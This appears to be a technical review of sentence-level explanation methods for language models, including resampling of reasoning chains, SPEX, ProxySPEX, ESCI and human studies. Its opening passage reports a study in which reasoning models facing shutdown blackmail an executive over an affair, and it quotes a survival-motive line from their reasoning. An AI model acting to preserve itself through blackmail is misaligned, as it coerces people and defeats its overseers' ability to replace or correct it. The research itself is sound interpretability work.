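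The researchers used the method to examine blackmail by AI systems in a fictional scenario. The model manages a company's e-mail and learns from messages that an executive plans to wipe the model at five o'clock and is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. Another language model classified the outcomes.

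Some chains of thought contain statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which seem to reveal a motive. These statements had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four interventions. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, small enough that it could be sampling noise. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had much more influence. The simpler measure from *Thought Anchors* showed little difference between the types of sentence.

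The high score for plans may be partly due to how the new measure selects continuations. A chain of thought in which no blackmail plan ever appears is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever caused the plan to be absent. The low score for statements about survival is harder to explain this way. It indicates that the model would usually have chosen blackmail without writing them, but it doesn't prove that self-preservation plays no part inside the model. Macar and colleagues describe it as a null finding and note that their measures use only the text.

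They also tested whether researchers can replace resampling with a simple edit. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or mentioning ethical concerns. Some were handwritten, some came from other chains of thought, and some were selected after resampling the model at the same point. The first two kinds had little effect on the final decision. The resampled sentences had a much larger effect, and in some cases eliminated blackmail completely. In the text right after the insertion, the model ignored 24.5 per cent of the handwritten sentences but only 11.4 per cent of the resampled ones. This is another case of the out-of-distribution problem, because a sentence that the model would not have written at that point is a poor test of how it normally reasons.

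Sentence scores are least informative when an influence is spread over the whole text. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 chains of thought that ended in the suggested answer but never mentioned the hint. They then copied the first sentences of each one into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The model gave the suggested answer more often as they copied more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had made many small choices slightly more favourable to the suggested answer, so no single sentence contained the error. In the hinted texts as a whole, the word "Wait" was 30 per cent less common.

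For such cases, they suggest combining many texts instead of examining one closely. To study how a model decided whether to invite job applicants to an interview, they generated 500 chains of thought for each version of a CV and continued each chain once from every sentence. They then grouped sentences with similar meanings and averaged the change in the chance of an invitation. Sentences that called an applicant overqualified were among those that most reduced this chance. Averaging made it possible to use so few continuations, but the result describes how the model treats a CV in general and doesn't explain a particular decision.

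### When the provider hides the reasoning

Resampling requires the full text of the reasoning and an API that lets the user submit the beginning of a chain of thought for the model to continue, but not token probabilities, weights or gradients. Both studies used open-weight models, which anyone can run this way.

If a provider hides the chain of thought, a user can't cut it at a chosen sentence. A summary of the reasoning doesn't help, because the model didn't continue from the summary when it produced its answer, and one sentence of the summary may stand for dozens of steps. The user can still remove sentences from the prompt and compare how often each final answer occurs, repeating each test enough times to control the noise. This shows which parts of the prompt mattered, but it treats the whole chain of thought as part of the black box.

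Only the provider, or someone it gives access to, can then resample the individual steps. That weakens a safeguard for explanations of this kind. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that someone other than the developer should compute them, because a developer could choose altered texts that conceal undesirable behaviour.

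## Reducing the number of model queries

Each altered prompt requires a run of the model, and with text-only access the model must also generate a new answer each time. A prompt of 15 sentences has $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ versions. Querying all of them would give exact Shapley values. Leave-one-out needs only 15 altered prompts but misses redundancy between sentences. The number of queries for LIME falls between the two. Rezaee and colleagues ran LIME on every version of a prompt up to a limit of 1,000, which any prompt of ten or more sentences reaches. At one second per query, run in sequence, leave-one-out would take 15 seconds, LIME 17 minutes and the full set nine hours.

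A method that uses fewer queries has to assume something about the outputs it doesn't observe. *ContextCite* assumes that the sentences' effects add up and that only a few sentences matter. An additive surrogate can't represent redundancy between sentences, however many queries it uses. The surrogate could also have a weight for every pair and triple of sentences, but it would then need 575 weights for a 15-sentence prompt. With weights for all sets of up to five sentences, it would need about 79 million for a 100-sentence prompt.

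Sparsity is the assumption that nearly all of these weights are close to zero. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) explains how this reduces the number of queries, using a rule of thumb from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from few measurements. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of important weights, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from 15 candidates to 575 would therefore little more than double the queries if the number of important weights stayed the same.

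### SPEX

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) use this assumption in *SPEX* to find interactions among as many as 1,000 units. They describe the model's outputs with a Fourier transform:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T), \qquad F(T) = \frac{1}{2^M} \sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S)$$

As before, $v(S)$ is the output when the text contains only the sentences in $S$, and $M$ is the number of sentences. Each set of sentences $T$ has a coefficient $F(T)$. The sum adds $F(T)$ if the text contains an even number of the sentences in $T$ and subtracts it if the number is odd.

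For the three-sentence film review, with its two redundant complaints (A and B) and its praise (C), the coefficients are as follows:

| Set $T$ | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F(T)$ | 0.7375 | −0.1125 | −0.1125 | 0.0625 | −0.1125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |

The coefficient for the two complaints together is as large as the coefficient for either one. Adding a term for the pair A, B to the best additive surrogate raises its $R^2$ from 0.69 to 0.99, so the last three coefficients add little to the fit.

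Computing the coefficients directly from the formula would require every version of the text. SPEX finds the large ones from a sample:

1. It picks a few hundred versions of the text according to a random rule and applies the Fourier transform to their outputs alone. The result is a list of sums, each combining many coefficients that these versions can't tell apart. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one large one.
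2. To find out which set a large coefficient belongs to, it repeats the queries with a group of sentences switched, so that present sentences become absent and absent ones present. This reverses the coefficient's sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched sentences. The pattern of signs over many such groups identifies the set.
3. It subtracts each coefficient it has found from the other sums that contain it. This can leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, so the search continues until it finds no more.

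Kang and colleagues take the groups in step 2 from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. Such codes let a receiver reconstruct a message even if noise has corrupted part of it, and SPEX can likewise identify a set even if some of the signs are wrong.

With the default settings, SPEX uses 21,504 samples for a text of 12 to 36 units and 31,488 for one of 93 to 215. These samples cover about two thirds of the possible versions of a 15-sentence prompt, but only a tiny fraction of those of a 100-sentence text. A smaller setting uses 1,344 samples for 15 sentences. Kang and colleagues note that for short inputs it can be feasible to list all interactions up to a certain size and fit them with Lasso, without the coding method.

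One test of SPEX used sentences as units on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the output measure was based on the probability of the model's original answer. The table gives the average $R^2$ on random removals. The middle columns show regressions that include every pair, or every pair and triple, where these were feasible.

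| Sentences in the input | LIME | All pairs | All pairs and triples | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 16–31 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 32–63 | 0.44 | 0.59 | – | 0.57 |
| 64–127 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.63 |

Interactions clearly matter for these questions, since LIME does worst at every length. The evidence for SPEX's method of finding them is more mixed. In the two middle rows, a regression that lists the interactions does slightly better than SPEX. In the top row, the sample was larger than the number of possible versions for inputs of up to 14 sentences, so SPEX had probably already queried most of the test texts. SPEX's advantage is clearest in the last row, where it leads LIME by 0.10 and listing every pair was no longer practical.

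Kang and colleagues also give an example in which deleting a sentence supports SPEX's explanation. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley moves away from the five people, and added a final sentence warning that pulling the lever may cause physical strain. When asked whether it is true that "You should not pull the lever", Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave the correct answer, "true", only 11.8 per cent of the time. SPEX gave many words in the final sentence negative scores, even though the warning is another reason not to pull the lever. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8 per cent.

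### ProxySPEX

*ProxySPEX* also assumes that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a set of units has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too. The film review fits this pattern, since A, B and the pair A, B all have large coefficients. Butler and colleagues checked the assumption on film reviews and on images with captions. They took the sets with the largest coefficients and removed one member at a time. On average, more than 80 per cent of these smaller sets were also among those with the largest coefficients.

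ProxySPEX queries the model on random versions of the text and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A tree might first split the texts by whether sentence A is present and then split each group by whether sentence B is present, so it can find the pair by first finding A alone. The trees run on the user's own computer and require no further queries. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest.

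Butler and colleagues ran ProxySPEX with $\alpha\, n \log_2 n$ queries for $n$ units, with $\alpha$ between 2 and 8. For 100 sentences this gives about 1,300 to 5,300 queries, compared with the roughly 20,000 they quote for SPEX. For 15 sentences it gives 117 to 469, but they didn't test prompts that short, as their HotpotQA inputs had at least 64 sentences. They report that ProxySPEX needs about a tenth of SPEX's queries for equally faithful explanations, and that its surrogate is about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than an additive one fitted with Lasso. Total time fell by less than the number of queries did, by a factor of three for a small sentiment classifier and five for a larger model of images and text.

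The hierarchy assumption can fail. Suppose a prompt contains the instructions "Reverse the label" and "Now reverse it again". Removing either one changes the answer, but removing both restores it. The average effect of each instruction over all versions of the prompt is therefore zero, so a tree that splits on the most useful single sentence gains nothing by splitting on either. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that boosted trees do poorly when an interaction has a large effect but its subsets do not.

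Both methods also produce more output than a person can easily read. ProxySPEX needed about 200 coefficients to keep its fidelity in two tests, and the papers on both methods acknowledge that interactions are harder to interpret than single scores. A program can convert the coefficients into Shapley values, but the averaging removes the interactions.

### ESCI: an explainer trained once per model

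SPEX and ProxySPEX need new model queries for every text they explain. Rezaee and colleagues train their explainer, ESCI, in advance, so it needs no queries to explain a new response. They collect 20,000 prompts and responses from the target model and train two networks on them.

The first network is an energy-based surrogate. It gives any pair of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ a number, the energy $E(x,y)$, which should be low if the two belong together. Energies don't have to add up to 1 over all possible responses, as probabilities would, so the network never has to consider every text the model could have written. It learns by comparing each real pair $(x_i, y_i)$ with a set $\mathcal{N}_i$ of false ones:

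$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{h(x_i, y_i)}{h(x_i, y_i) + \sum_{(x',y') \in \mathcal{N}_i} h(x', y')}, \qquad h(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{E(x,y)}{\tau}\right)$$

The loss is small if the real pair has a much lower energy than the false ones. The constant $\tau$, here 0.1, sets how strongly differences in energy affect the loss. With one false pair, the loss is 0.69 if the two energies are equal, and 0.05 if the real pair has an energy of 0.2 and the false one 0.5.

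Rezaee and colleagues use two kinds of false pair, each with its own loss, and give the second far more weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}} + 0.9\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}}$$

For $\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}$, the false response to the same prompt comes from a person or another language model, so the surrogate learns the target model's style. For $\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}}$, the program cuts sentences from prompts and responses and mismatches the remaining parts, so the surrogate learns which content goes with which. Rezaee and colleagues tested a surrogate trained with both on 500 response sentences, each with one prompt sentence that supported it and one that was only on the same topic. The surrogate gave the supporting sentence the lower energy in 95.4 per cent of cases, compared with 84.2 per cent when trained with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}}$ alone and 57.2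 per cent with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}$ alone. Another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, wrote the test cases, so they measure how well the surrogate recognises support between sentences, not whether the target model used the supporting sentence.

The second network, the interpreter, gives each prompt sentence a value between 0 and 1. These values form a mask $\hat m$, which divides the prompt into a selected part $\tilde x = x \odot \hat m$ and a remainder $x - \tilde x$. The symbol $\odot$ means that the program multiplies each sentence's embedding by its value. For $y_T$, the response sentences that the user has chosen to explain, the interpreter minimises

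$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = E(\tilde x, y_T) - E(x - \tilde x, y_T) + \lambda_{\text{sparse}} \lVert \hat m \rVert_1.$$

The first term rewards a selection that fits the chosen response sentences, and the second rewards leaving nothing relevant unselected. The third, a small constant times the sum of the mask values, discourages the network from selecting the entire prompt.

At intervals during training, ESCI sends the target model a prompt containing only the selected sentences and updates the surrogate with the new response. No other step tests how the model responds when sentences are missing. Rezaee and colleagues consider this step optional for standard benchmarks.

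### When the training pays for itself

LIME makes 1,000 queries per prompt, so explaining 20 prompts takes 20,000 queries, as many as ESCI needs for its training data. Rezaee and colleagues therefore put the break-even point at 20 prompts. Their total for ESCI equals the size of the training dataset, so it appears to leave out the extra queries with selected sentences.

LIME at its limit needs many model queries. The table shows how many 15-sentence prompts a user would have to explain before ESCI used fewer queries than other methods.

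| Method | Queries per prompt | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 15 | about 1,330 prompts |
| *ContextCite*, smallest tested setting | 32 | 625 prompts |
| C-LIME, 5 to 10 per sentence | 75 to 150 | about 130 to 270 prompts |
| ProxySPEX | 117 to 469 | about 40 to 170 prompts |
| LIME, limited to 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 prompts |
| SPEX, default setting | up to 21,504 | 1 prompt |
| Every version | 32,768 | 1 prompt |

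The table counts all queries equally, although computing the probability of an existing answer usually takes less computation than generating a new one. Training the networks also took about 30 hours on two graphics processors. ESCI therefore makes sense for someone who audits one model on thousands of similar prompts, but not for a user who wants explanations for a few puzzling answers.

### Results on WikiBio

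Rezaee and colleagues tested the fidelity of the explanations on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies from Wikipedia. They turned the facts in each article's information box into short sentences such as "The debutyear is 1993." and told Llama-3.1-8B to write a biography from these facts alone. The explanation had to identify the facts that led the model to write a given sentence of the biography.

One baseline is a text-only version of LIME that removes whole sentences from the prompt. The model writes a new biography from each altered prompt, and BERTScore, the token-matching measure described earlier, compares that biography with the sentence to be explained. Lasso then fits a linear surrogate, using LIME's usual weights with a width of $\sigma = 0.25$. Another baseline, string matching, searches for prompt sentences that share names, dates or similar words with the response sentence.

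Sufficiency here is how much of the response sentence is preserved when the model receives only the selected facts. Comprehensiveness is how much is preserved when those facts are removed, so lower is better, the reverse of the usual definition. The gap is sufficiency minus comprehensiveness. Rezaee and colleagues prefer to measure preservation by entailment, which here means whether the new biography implies the old sentence.

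| Method | Sufficiency (entailment) | Comprehensiveness (entailment) | Gap (entailment) | Gap (cosine similarity) | Gap (log-likelihood) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Text-only LIME | 0.659 | 0.529 | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| String matching | 0.602 | 0.542 | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, asked to score the facts | 0.625 | 0.505 | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
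| Llama-3.1-8B, asked about its own text | 0.523 | 0.457 | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random choice | 0.408 | 0.652 | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

The ranking depends on the measure. Under entailment, ESCI comes close to LIME and beats string matching. Under cosine similarity, ESCI's gap falls almost to zero while LIME's grows to 0.301. String matching is far ahead under log-likelihood, probably because the biographies repeat many facts nearly word for word.

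Each measure has a weakness that could favour one side. Rezaee and colleagues avoided using embedding similarity inside LIME so that the cosine test would not favour LIME for fitting the same measure. But BERTScore and embedding similarity ranked text almost identically in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments, so LIME may still have had an advantage. The entailment measure compares only entailment with contradiction and ignores "neutral". A biography that leaves out a fact neither implies nor contradicts it, so the score for an omission may mean little. This might help explain why about half of the entailment score remains after the selected facts are removed.

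The gap also depends on how many facts a method selects. If a method selected a random half of the prompt, its gap would be about zero on average, because the selected and removed halves would be interchangeable. The negative gap for random choice therefore suggests that it usually selected less than half. Some of ESCI's lead over random choice could come from selecting more facts, and a random baseline that selects the same number of facts as ESCI would show whether it does.

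Even so, ESCI doesn't beat LIME or Gemini-2.5-Flash on any of the three measures. Its advantage over LIME is that it needs fewer queries to the target model. Scoring with Gemini also avoids querying the target model, but the user has to pay for Gemini. Where probabilities are available, leave-one-out reached a gap of 0.123 under entailment, slightly better than ESCI. It needs about 15 queries per prompt and no training.

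Rezaee and colleagues also report results for Gemma-2-9B, but these are weak evidence that the findings replicate. Under entailment, ESCI, text-only LIME, string matching and Gemini-2.5-Flash each score exactly 0.180 higher on sufficiency and exactly 0.060 higher on comprehensiveness for Gemma than for Llama. Separate measurements on two models would be very unlikely to differ by the same amounts for all four methods.

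### Association and influence

Rezaee and colleagues describe ESCI as observational, not causal, and the difference can matter. Suppose a prompt reads "Paris is the capital of France. What is the capital of France?" and the model answers "Paris". The first sentence fits the answer, so ESCI would probably mark it as influential, but the model would almost certainly give the same answer without it. Leave-one-out would reveal this with one query, whereas ESCI has learned mainly from complete prompts and their responses.

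Such scores are hard to judge without removing anything from the prompt. In one published example, a user asks what would happen if they put the wrong fuel in a Nissan Versa, and GPT-4o-mini recommends regular petrol. ESCI gives the fragment "fuel octane" a score of 0.88 and the actual question 0.12, whereas GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, when asked to score the prompt, both give the fragment 0 and the question 0.70. Removing the fragment and then the question would test both explanations.

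ESCI also needs separate training for each target model and task, and the tested versions accept at most 20 or 24 prompt sentences. If a provider replaces the model behind an API, ESCI's explanations still reflect the old one until someone retrains it on new responses. Rezaee and colleagues tested ESCI on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o-mini, all small models from 2024. Its accuracy on the long prompts and much more capable models of 2026 is unknown.

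## What readers understand from sentence explanations

The fidelity tests compare an explanation with a model's behaviour but do not measure what readers understand from it. A reader can misunderstand an accurate explanation, or prefer a less accurate one because it is easier to read.

### Context and precision

The main argument for sentences is that they carry context. In *Sentence-Based Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) learned from GUTEK's explanation of a negative film review that "worst" described the villain, that the film needed more energy and spunk, and that the phantom was badly played. This was their own informal reading of a few examples, and they didn't test it on other people.

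Another example shows that the added context takes longer to read. For a long review of *Lawrence of Arabia*, LIME's explanation is a list of ten words, while GUTEK's lists all 21 units of the review with their scores. A reader can scan the ten words in seconds, but "war", "ends" and "video" explain little on their own. Reading GUTEK's list takes as long as reading the review. One of the units is just "e .", because the sentence splitter cut the name T. E. Lawrence at the initials.

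A highlighted sentence also doesn't show which of its words mattered. If an explanation highlights "The acting is wooden and the film lasts three dull hours", the classifier may have relied on "wooden", "dull" or "hours". The classifier in Rychener and colleagues' examples counted single words and phrases of up to three words, but only those that occurred at least four times, so it could have treated "worst villain" as a unit only if that phrase was that common.

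Readers also have to guess when an explanation consists of single words. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) reports interviews with people who saw the words a classifier used to detect fake reviews. Participants often ignored the words or invented reasons for them that had no basis in the model's behaviour. When the researchers added descriptions of the language patterns behind the words, eight participants began to reason about those patterns instead. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which also concerns fake reviews, most participants disliked highlighted words, though a few found them quick to use. Some asked for highlights combined with written explanations.

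These results count against showing words alone, but they only indirectly support showing sentences. The participants wanted to know why a passage mattered, and a highlighted sentence only gives them more of the original text.

### The crowd study

Zafar and colleagues compared word and sentence highlights in a study of workers from Toloka, a paid crowdsourcing site. Each worker labelled 50 texts under one of three conditions: no highlights, highlighted words or highlighted sentences. One task was to decide whether a film review was positive or negative, and the other was to decide whether a Wikipedia excerpt was promotional or neutral in tone. The highlights marked the 10 per cent of the text that mattered most to a BERT classifier according to the explanation. Workers could read the whole text and had to give its true label, not predict the classifier's.

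The film reviews received 2,150 annotations and the Wikipedia excerpts 1,950. The times are averages and appear to cover all 50 texts.

| Condition | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: time | Wikipedia: accuracy | Wikipedia: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 0.87 | 2,111 s | 0.62 | 2,292 s |
| Words | 0.80 | 2,084 s | 0.61 | 3,134 s |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 2,104 s | 0.65 | 2,047 s |

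Workers were most accurate on film reviews when they saw no highlights. On Wikipedia excerpts, workers who saw highlighted sentences were the most accurate and the fastest, taking about 41 seconds per excerpt compared with 63 for those who saw highlighted words. Zafar and colleagues suggest that highlights may help only when a task is difficult.

The paper calls the advantage of sentences over words significant, but its tests don't support this. The researchers lowered their significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.017 to allow for several comparisons. The comparison of words with sentences gave p = 0.03 for film reviews and p = 0.10 for Wikipedia, so neither difference was significant. For Wikipedia, the test for any difference among the three conditions was not significant either (p = 0.19).

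The same overall test was clearly significant for film reviews (p = 0.001), but mainly because accuracy was lower with highlighted words than with no highlights. The same kind of test on the rounded accuracies gives p below 0.001 for that comparison and about 0.10 for highlighted sentences against no highlights.

These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the tests treat annotations as independent even though each worker supplied 50. The Wikipedia annotations came from 12 completed surveys without highlights, 12 with word highlights and 15 with sentence highlights, so a few unusually careful or careless workers could have shifted an average. The paper doesn't report a significance test for the times. If the spreads it reports are standard deviations across workers, a rough t-test of 3,134 against 2,047 seconds gives p ≈ 0.07.

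Zafar and colleagues also combine accuracy and speed in the information transfer rate:

$$\mathrm{ITR} = \frac{I(y_h, y)}{t}$$

Here $t$ is the average time per text, and $I(y_h, y)$ is the mutual information between the workers' labels and the true ones, which is how much a worker's answer reveals about the true label. On Wikipedia, the rate was 0.0007 bits per second with words and 0.0018 with sentences, an increase of over 150 per cent.

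The accuracies behind that figure are less impressive. With two equally common labels, an accuracy of 0.61 provides 0.035 bits per answer and an accuracy of 0.65 provides 0.066, so a gain of four percentage points nearly doubles the information. Each rate's spread was also about as large as the rate itself. In the full Wikipedia dataset, 71 per cent of articles have the same label. If the survey used the same mix, a worker who always chose that label would have beaten the average accuracy in every condition.

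The highlighted sentences weren't always complete, because the researchers shortened any that exceeded the 10 per cent limit. The average film review has 232 words in ten sentences, so the limit allowed about 23 words, or one average sentence. Many longer sentences must have lost some of the context that is supposed to be their advantage.

A larger limitation is that people can label a review correctly without learning anything about the classifier. Zafar and colleagues argue that labelling a text and predicting the model's output are almost the same task here, because the classifier correctly classified 92 per cent of the film reviews and 94 per cent of the Wikipedia articles in its test data. But with so few errors, the study provides little evidence about whether highlights help people notice the classifier's mistakes. Finding the true label is enough for some uses, such as when a moderator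 uses highlights to read faster, but a developer looking for flaws in the classifier needs to know what it will do.

### How practitioners judged MExGen

Monteiro Paes and colleagues analysed answers from 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company, who compared highlighted versions of news articles that DistilBART had summarised. The study used ten articles. For each pair of versions, the practitioners chose the one that better explained how the model had produced the summary, and the one they preferred.

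In one question, the practitioners chose between scores for whole sentences and MExGen's mixed display of sentence and phrase scores. They chose the mixed display 56.2 per cent of the time and sentences alone 43.8 per cent, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

Readers' judgements of fidelity often differed from the automated results. The table compares pairs of scoring methods on the same model and news dataset. The automated score is the area under the deletion curve, where higher is better. The significance threshold for the human comparison was again about 0.017.

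| Comparison | Automated scores | Practitioners' judgement of fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME and L-SHAP | 13.6 and 13.8 | C-LIME better (p = 0.011) |
| C-LIME and PartitionSHAP | 13.6 and 9.4 | No clear difference (p = 0.57) |
| L-SHAP and PartitionSHAP | 13.8 and 9.4 | No clear difference (p = 0.046) |

The practitioners saw a difference where the automated test found almost none, and no clear difference where it found a large one. Part of this mismatch may be because the practitioners' ten articles were not typical of the 1,000 in the automated test. The practitioners also judged explanations based on BERTScore more faithful than those based on the model's own probabilities (57 to 35 per cent), although the latter had done well across the automated measures.

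Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the study measures perceived fidelity. The practitioners saw only the highlighted articles and the summaries, so their judgements reflect how plausible the explanations seemed.

### Predicting what a model will do

A more informative test is whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour, which researchers call simulatability. In one common version, the predictor sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to another, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. The increase in accuracy measures how useful the explanation is.

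Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used this test to compare word-level with sentence-level explanations. They took 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD 2.0 and ran MExGen on three open-weight models. A template turned the top-scoring word or sentence into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the text. The predictor, GPT-5-mini, was another language model that also saw the passage. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of answers GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

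| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top sentence and top word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Fluent rewrite of the top evidence | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's explanation after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's reasoning before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Single words were useless for this purpose, while single sentences helped with all three models. Showing three sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points, but three words still helped little. Hong and Roth used DeepSeek-R1 as a second predictor for Llama's answers, and it also gained more from sentences than from the other kinds of highlighted evidence.

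Some of these gains may come from how the predictor responds to wording. Adding a word to the sentence reduced the gain for every model, even though it should not make the explanation less informative. The fluent rewrite, which was supposed to add no new evidence, lost most of the gain.

An explanation can also help by revealing something about the passage instead of the model. Hong and Roth tested this by giving the predictor Llama's written reasoning and asking it to predict the other two models' answers. The average gain was 18.2 points, about three quarters of the 24.0-point gain for predicting Llama itself, so most of the benefit was not specific to Llama. The same test on highlighted sentences would show how much they reveal about a particular model.

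People may also not benefit as much as GPT-5-mini did. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions, with and without explanations that GPT-4 had written. Explanations raised accuracy from 0.614 to 0.634, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Language models that did the prediction task in the same paper gained 0.15 to 0.32 on average, depending on the predictor and the type of explanation. On the questions that people answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for coin flips.

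The study shows that a language model can gain far more from explanations than people do, but it doesn't compare words with sentences, because its explanations were prose. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that language models acting as predictors can bypass the explanation altogether. The advantage of sentences in the SQuAD test is therefore weak evidence of what people would understand, but a good reason to repeat the test with them.

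### How many units to show, and how large

Designers of an explanation have to choose both how many units to show and how large the units should be. Together, these choices determine how much text the reader must take in:

$$\text{words shown} = \text{number of units} \times \text{average words per unit}$$

An experiment that compares words with sentences can't keep both the amount of text and the number of units the same. Zafar and colleagues kept the amount of text constant, so workers saw either about 23 scattered words or roughly one sentence. Hong and Roth kept the number of units constant, so the predictor saw either one word or one sentence, which in SQuAD averages about 27 words. Sentences may have done better in the first study because one highlight is easier to follow than 23, and in the second because 27 words contain more information than one.

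An older experiment shows that the amount of text matters in itself. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier that selects a fixed share of a film review and labels the review using only that share. They showed people only the selected words and asked for the sentiment of the full review. The classifier had labelled all 100 reviews correctly, so the right answer was also the classifier's label.

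When people saw only the selected 10 per cent of the words in a text, their accuracy was 0.61, slightly worse than the 0.63 for randomly chosen words. At 40 per cent, their F1 scores were about 0.80 with selected words and 0.70 with random ones, and seeing more text helped little. The classifier could use a selection that people couldn't interpret, so an explanation can contain everything a model relies on and still be too short for a reader to understand.

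The number of units shown also affects fidelity. A reader who sees only the top sentence will probably assume that the others don't matter. In the film review with two redundant complaints, showing only one would hide the other, and even separate scores for both don't show that either complaint alone is enough for the model's prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a format that could help by showing pairs of text spans that interact. It notes that pairs of single tokens may not form a coherent statement.

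Larger units lower fidelity when their parts have separate effects. Suppose that in "The acting was superb, but the plot made no sense", the praise lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.30 and the complaint raises it by 0.35. The sentence scores only +0.05 and looks unimportant, although both clauses have strong effects.

Larger units can raise fidelity when the parts work together. Consider "The food was not good." and a classifier that responds only to its last two words (the numbers are invented):

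| Words present | Neither | "good" | "not" | "not" and "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "positive" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The whole sentence lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.1, so its score is −0.4. Dividing that score into Shapley values gives "not" −0.45 and "good" +0.05. A reader might conclude that "good" hardly matters, but deleting it would raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.4. The word raises the probability without "not" and lowers it with "not", so its average effect is close to zero. The sentence score avoids this error because it doesn't divide the effect between the words.

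Which unit has higher fidelity therefore depends on what the reader wants to predict. Let $w_i$ be the score of word $i$ in an additive surrogate. Removing all of sentence $j$ changes the surrogate's prediction by the sum of its word scores:

$$\beta_j = \sum_{i \in j} w_i$$

Adding up the scores of a sentence's words gives a possible score for that sentence. So for texts missing only whole sentences, the best word scores can't predict the output more accurately than the best sentence scores. For texts missing single words, the best word scores predict the output at least as accurately as the best sentence scores, because dividing each sentence score equally among its words gives a possible set of word scores.

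Explanations that use larger units can be more accurate simply because a program has fewer scores to estimate from its limited number of queries. Counting deleted words, however, favours small units. For example, changing the label of a film review required deleting 15 per cent of the text token by token, but 61 per cent sentence by sentence.

LIME's complexity term limits only the number of units, so a designer who switches from words to sentences should also limit the total amount of text.

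### Sentences first, words on request

One way to ease the conflict is to show sentence scores first and calculate word scores only when the reader opens a sentence. The reader of a ten-sentence review then starts with ten scores. Leave-one-out requires ten altered texts to score the sentences and another 23 to score the words in an average 23-word sentence. Scoring every word from the start would require 232.

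The word scores should add up to the sentence score. In "The food was not good.", leave-one-out gives "not" −0.8 and "good" −0.3, a total of −1.1, but the sentence scores only −0.4. Shapley values do add up to the sentence score if the program varies only the words in the opened sentence and leaves the other sentences in place. For a 23-word sentence, the program would have to estimate these values from a sample of word combinations, because there are more than eight million.

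Opposite effects within a sentence are still a problem. A reader has little reason to open a sentence with a score of +0.05, so the superb acting and the senseless plot could go unnoticed. A program can reduce this risk by also testing the clauses of low-scoring sentences, but this requires more queries. Readers should also be able to open any sentence, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that MExGen's users can choose which units to refine. Word scores also bring back the risk that the classifier responds to broken grammar, which is a reason to show them only as supporting detail.

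Results on combined displays are mixed. The practitioners had no clear preference between sentences alone and sentences with phrases, while GPT-5-mini predicted answers less accurately when it received a word along with the sentence. Both tests showed all the information at once, so they didn't measure how readers would do if they could start with sentences and ask for words when something was unclear.

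### Trust that an explanation hasn't earned

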